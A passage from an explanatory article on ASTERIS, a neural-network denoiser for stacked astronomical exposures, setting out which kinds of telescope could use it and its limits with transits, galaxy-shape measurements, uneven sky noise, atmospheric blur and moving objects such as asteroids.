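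Other plans are vaguer. Guo and colleagues expect next-generation telescopes to use the technology to study dark energy, dark matter, cosmic origins and exoplanets, according to a news item on the laboratory's website. Neither the news item nor Deng names a future telescope, not even Xuntian, China's planned space survey telescope, which would be a more obvious candidate because it will take images.

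ASTERIS is poorly suited to some of these aims. Astronomers find many exoplanets by measuring how a star dims for a few hours as a planet crosses it, and combining exposures into one image erases that change. One common way to study dark matter relies on measuring distortions of about 1% in the shapes of galaxies. Astronomers would have to show that the network changes shapes by much less than 1% before using denoised images for these measurements.

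### What each kind of telescope would need

Each new instrument would need its own trained model, as Subaru did. The other requirements depend on how a telescope observes.

| Kind of telescope | Supply of exposures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Space telescope observing one deep field | Usually enough | New training for each type of detector |
| Space telescope surveying a wide area | Often only a few per filter | Too few for the network, unless the survey revisits some fields |
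| Ground-based infrared camera | Hundreds of short ones | Changing sky brightness and blur |
| Ground-based visible-light survey | Many, spread over months or years | Variable and moving objects, as well as changing blur |
| Fibre spectrograph | Usually a few per target | A different kind of data |

A wide survey could train its model on a few fields that it visits often, then apply it elsewhere, but the smaller version of ASTERIS would still need four independent exposures of every field. Ground-based infrared cameras produce too many exposures. The deep Subaru image totals 2,088 seconds, or nearly 700 exposures of 3 seconds each, which astronomers would have to average in groups.

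The exposures in each group should have similar noise because ASTERIS calculates one σ for the whole stack. If moonlight or airglow makes the sky four times brighter in one of eight exposures, the noise in that exposure doubles, but σ for the stack rises by only 17%. About 4% of empty pixels in the noisy exposure then exceed the 3σ threshold and bypass the network, compared with 0.02% in the other seven. Astronomers could group exposures to even out the noise, or rescale each one by its own σ and change the way the network combines them.

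Atmospheric blur also varies between exposures. A star that is 0.5 arcseconds wide in one exposure and 1 arcsecond wide in another is four times brighter at its centre in the sharper one, so its central pixels may bypass the network in some exposures and enter it in others. As with misaligned exposures, the network would also learn to produce a typical blur. Possible remedies are to use only exposures of similar sharpness, which discards data, or to blur the sharper ones to match the rest, at the expense of detail.

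ASTERIS would tend to remove asteroids from images, much as it removes cosmic rays, because an asteroid appears in a different place in each exposure. A typical one between Mars and Jupiter drifts by about 30 arcseconds an hour, or half an arcsecond a minute. Removing asteroids is useful in a search for galaxies, but an asteroid survey would have to search the original exposures or align them along the asteroid's expected path. Supernova searches would need to compare images from different dates, with enough exposures on each date to denoise them separately.
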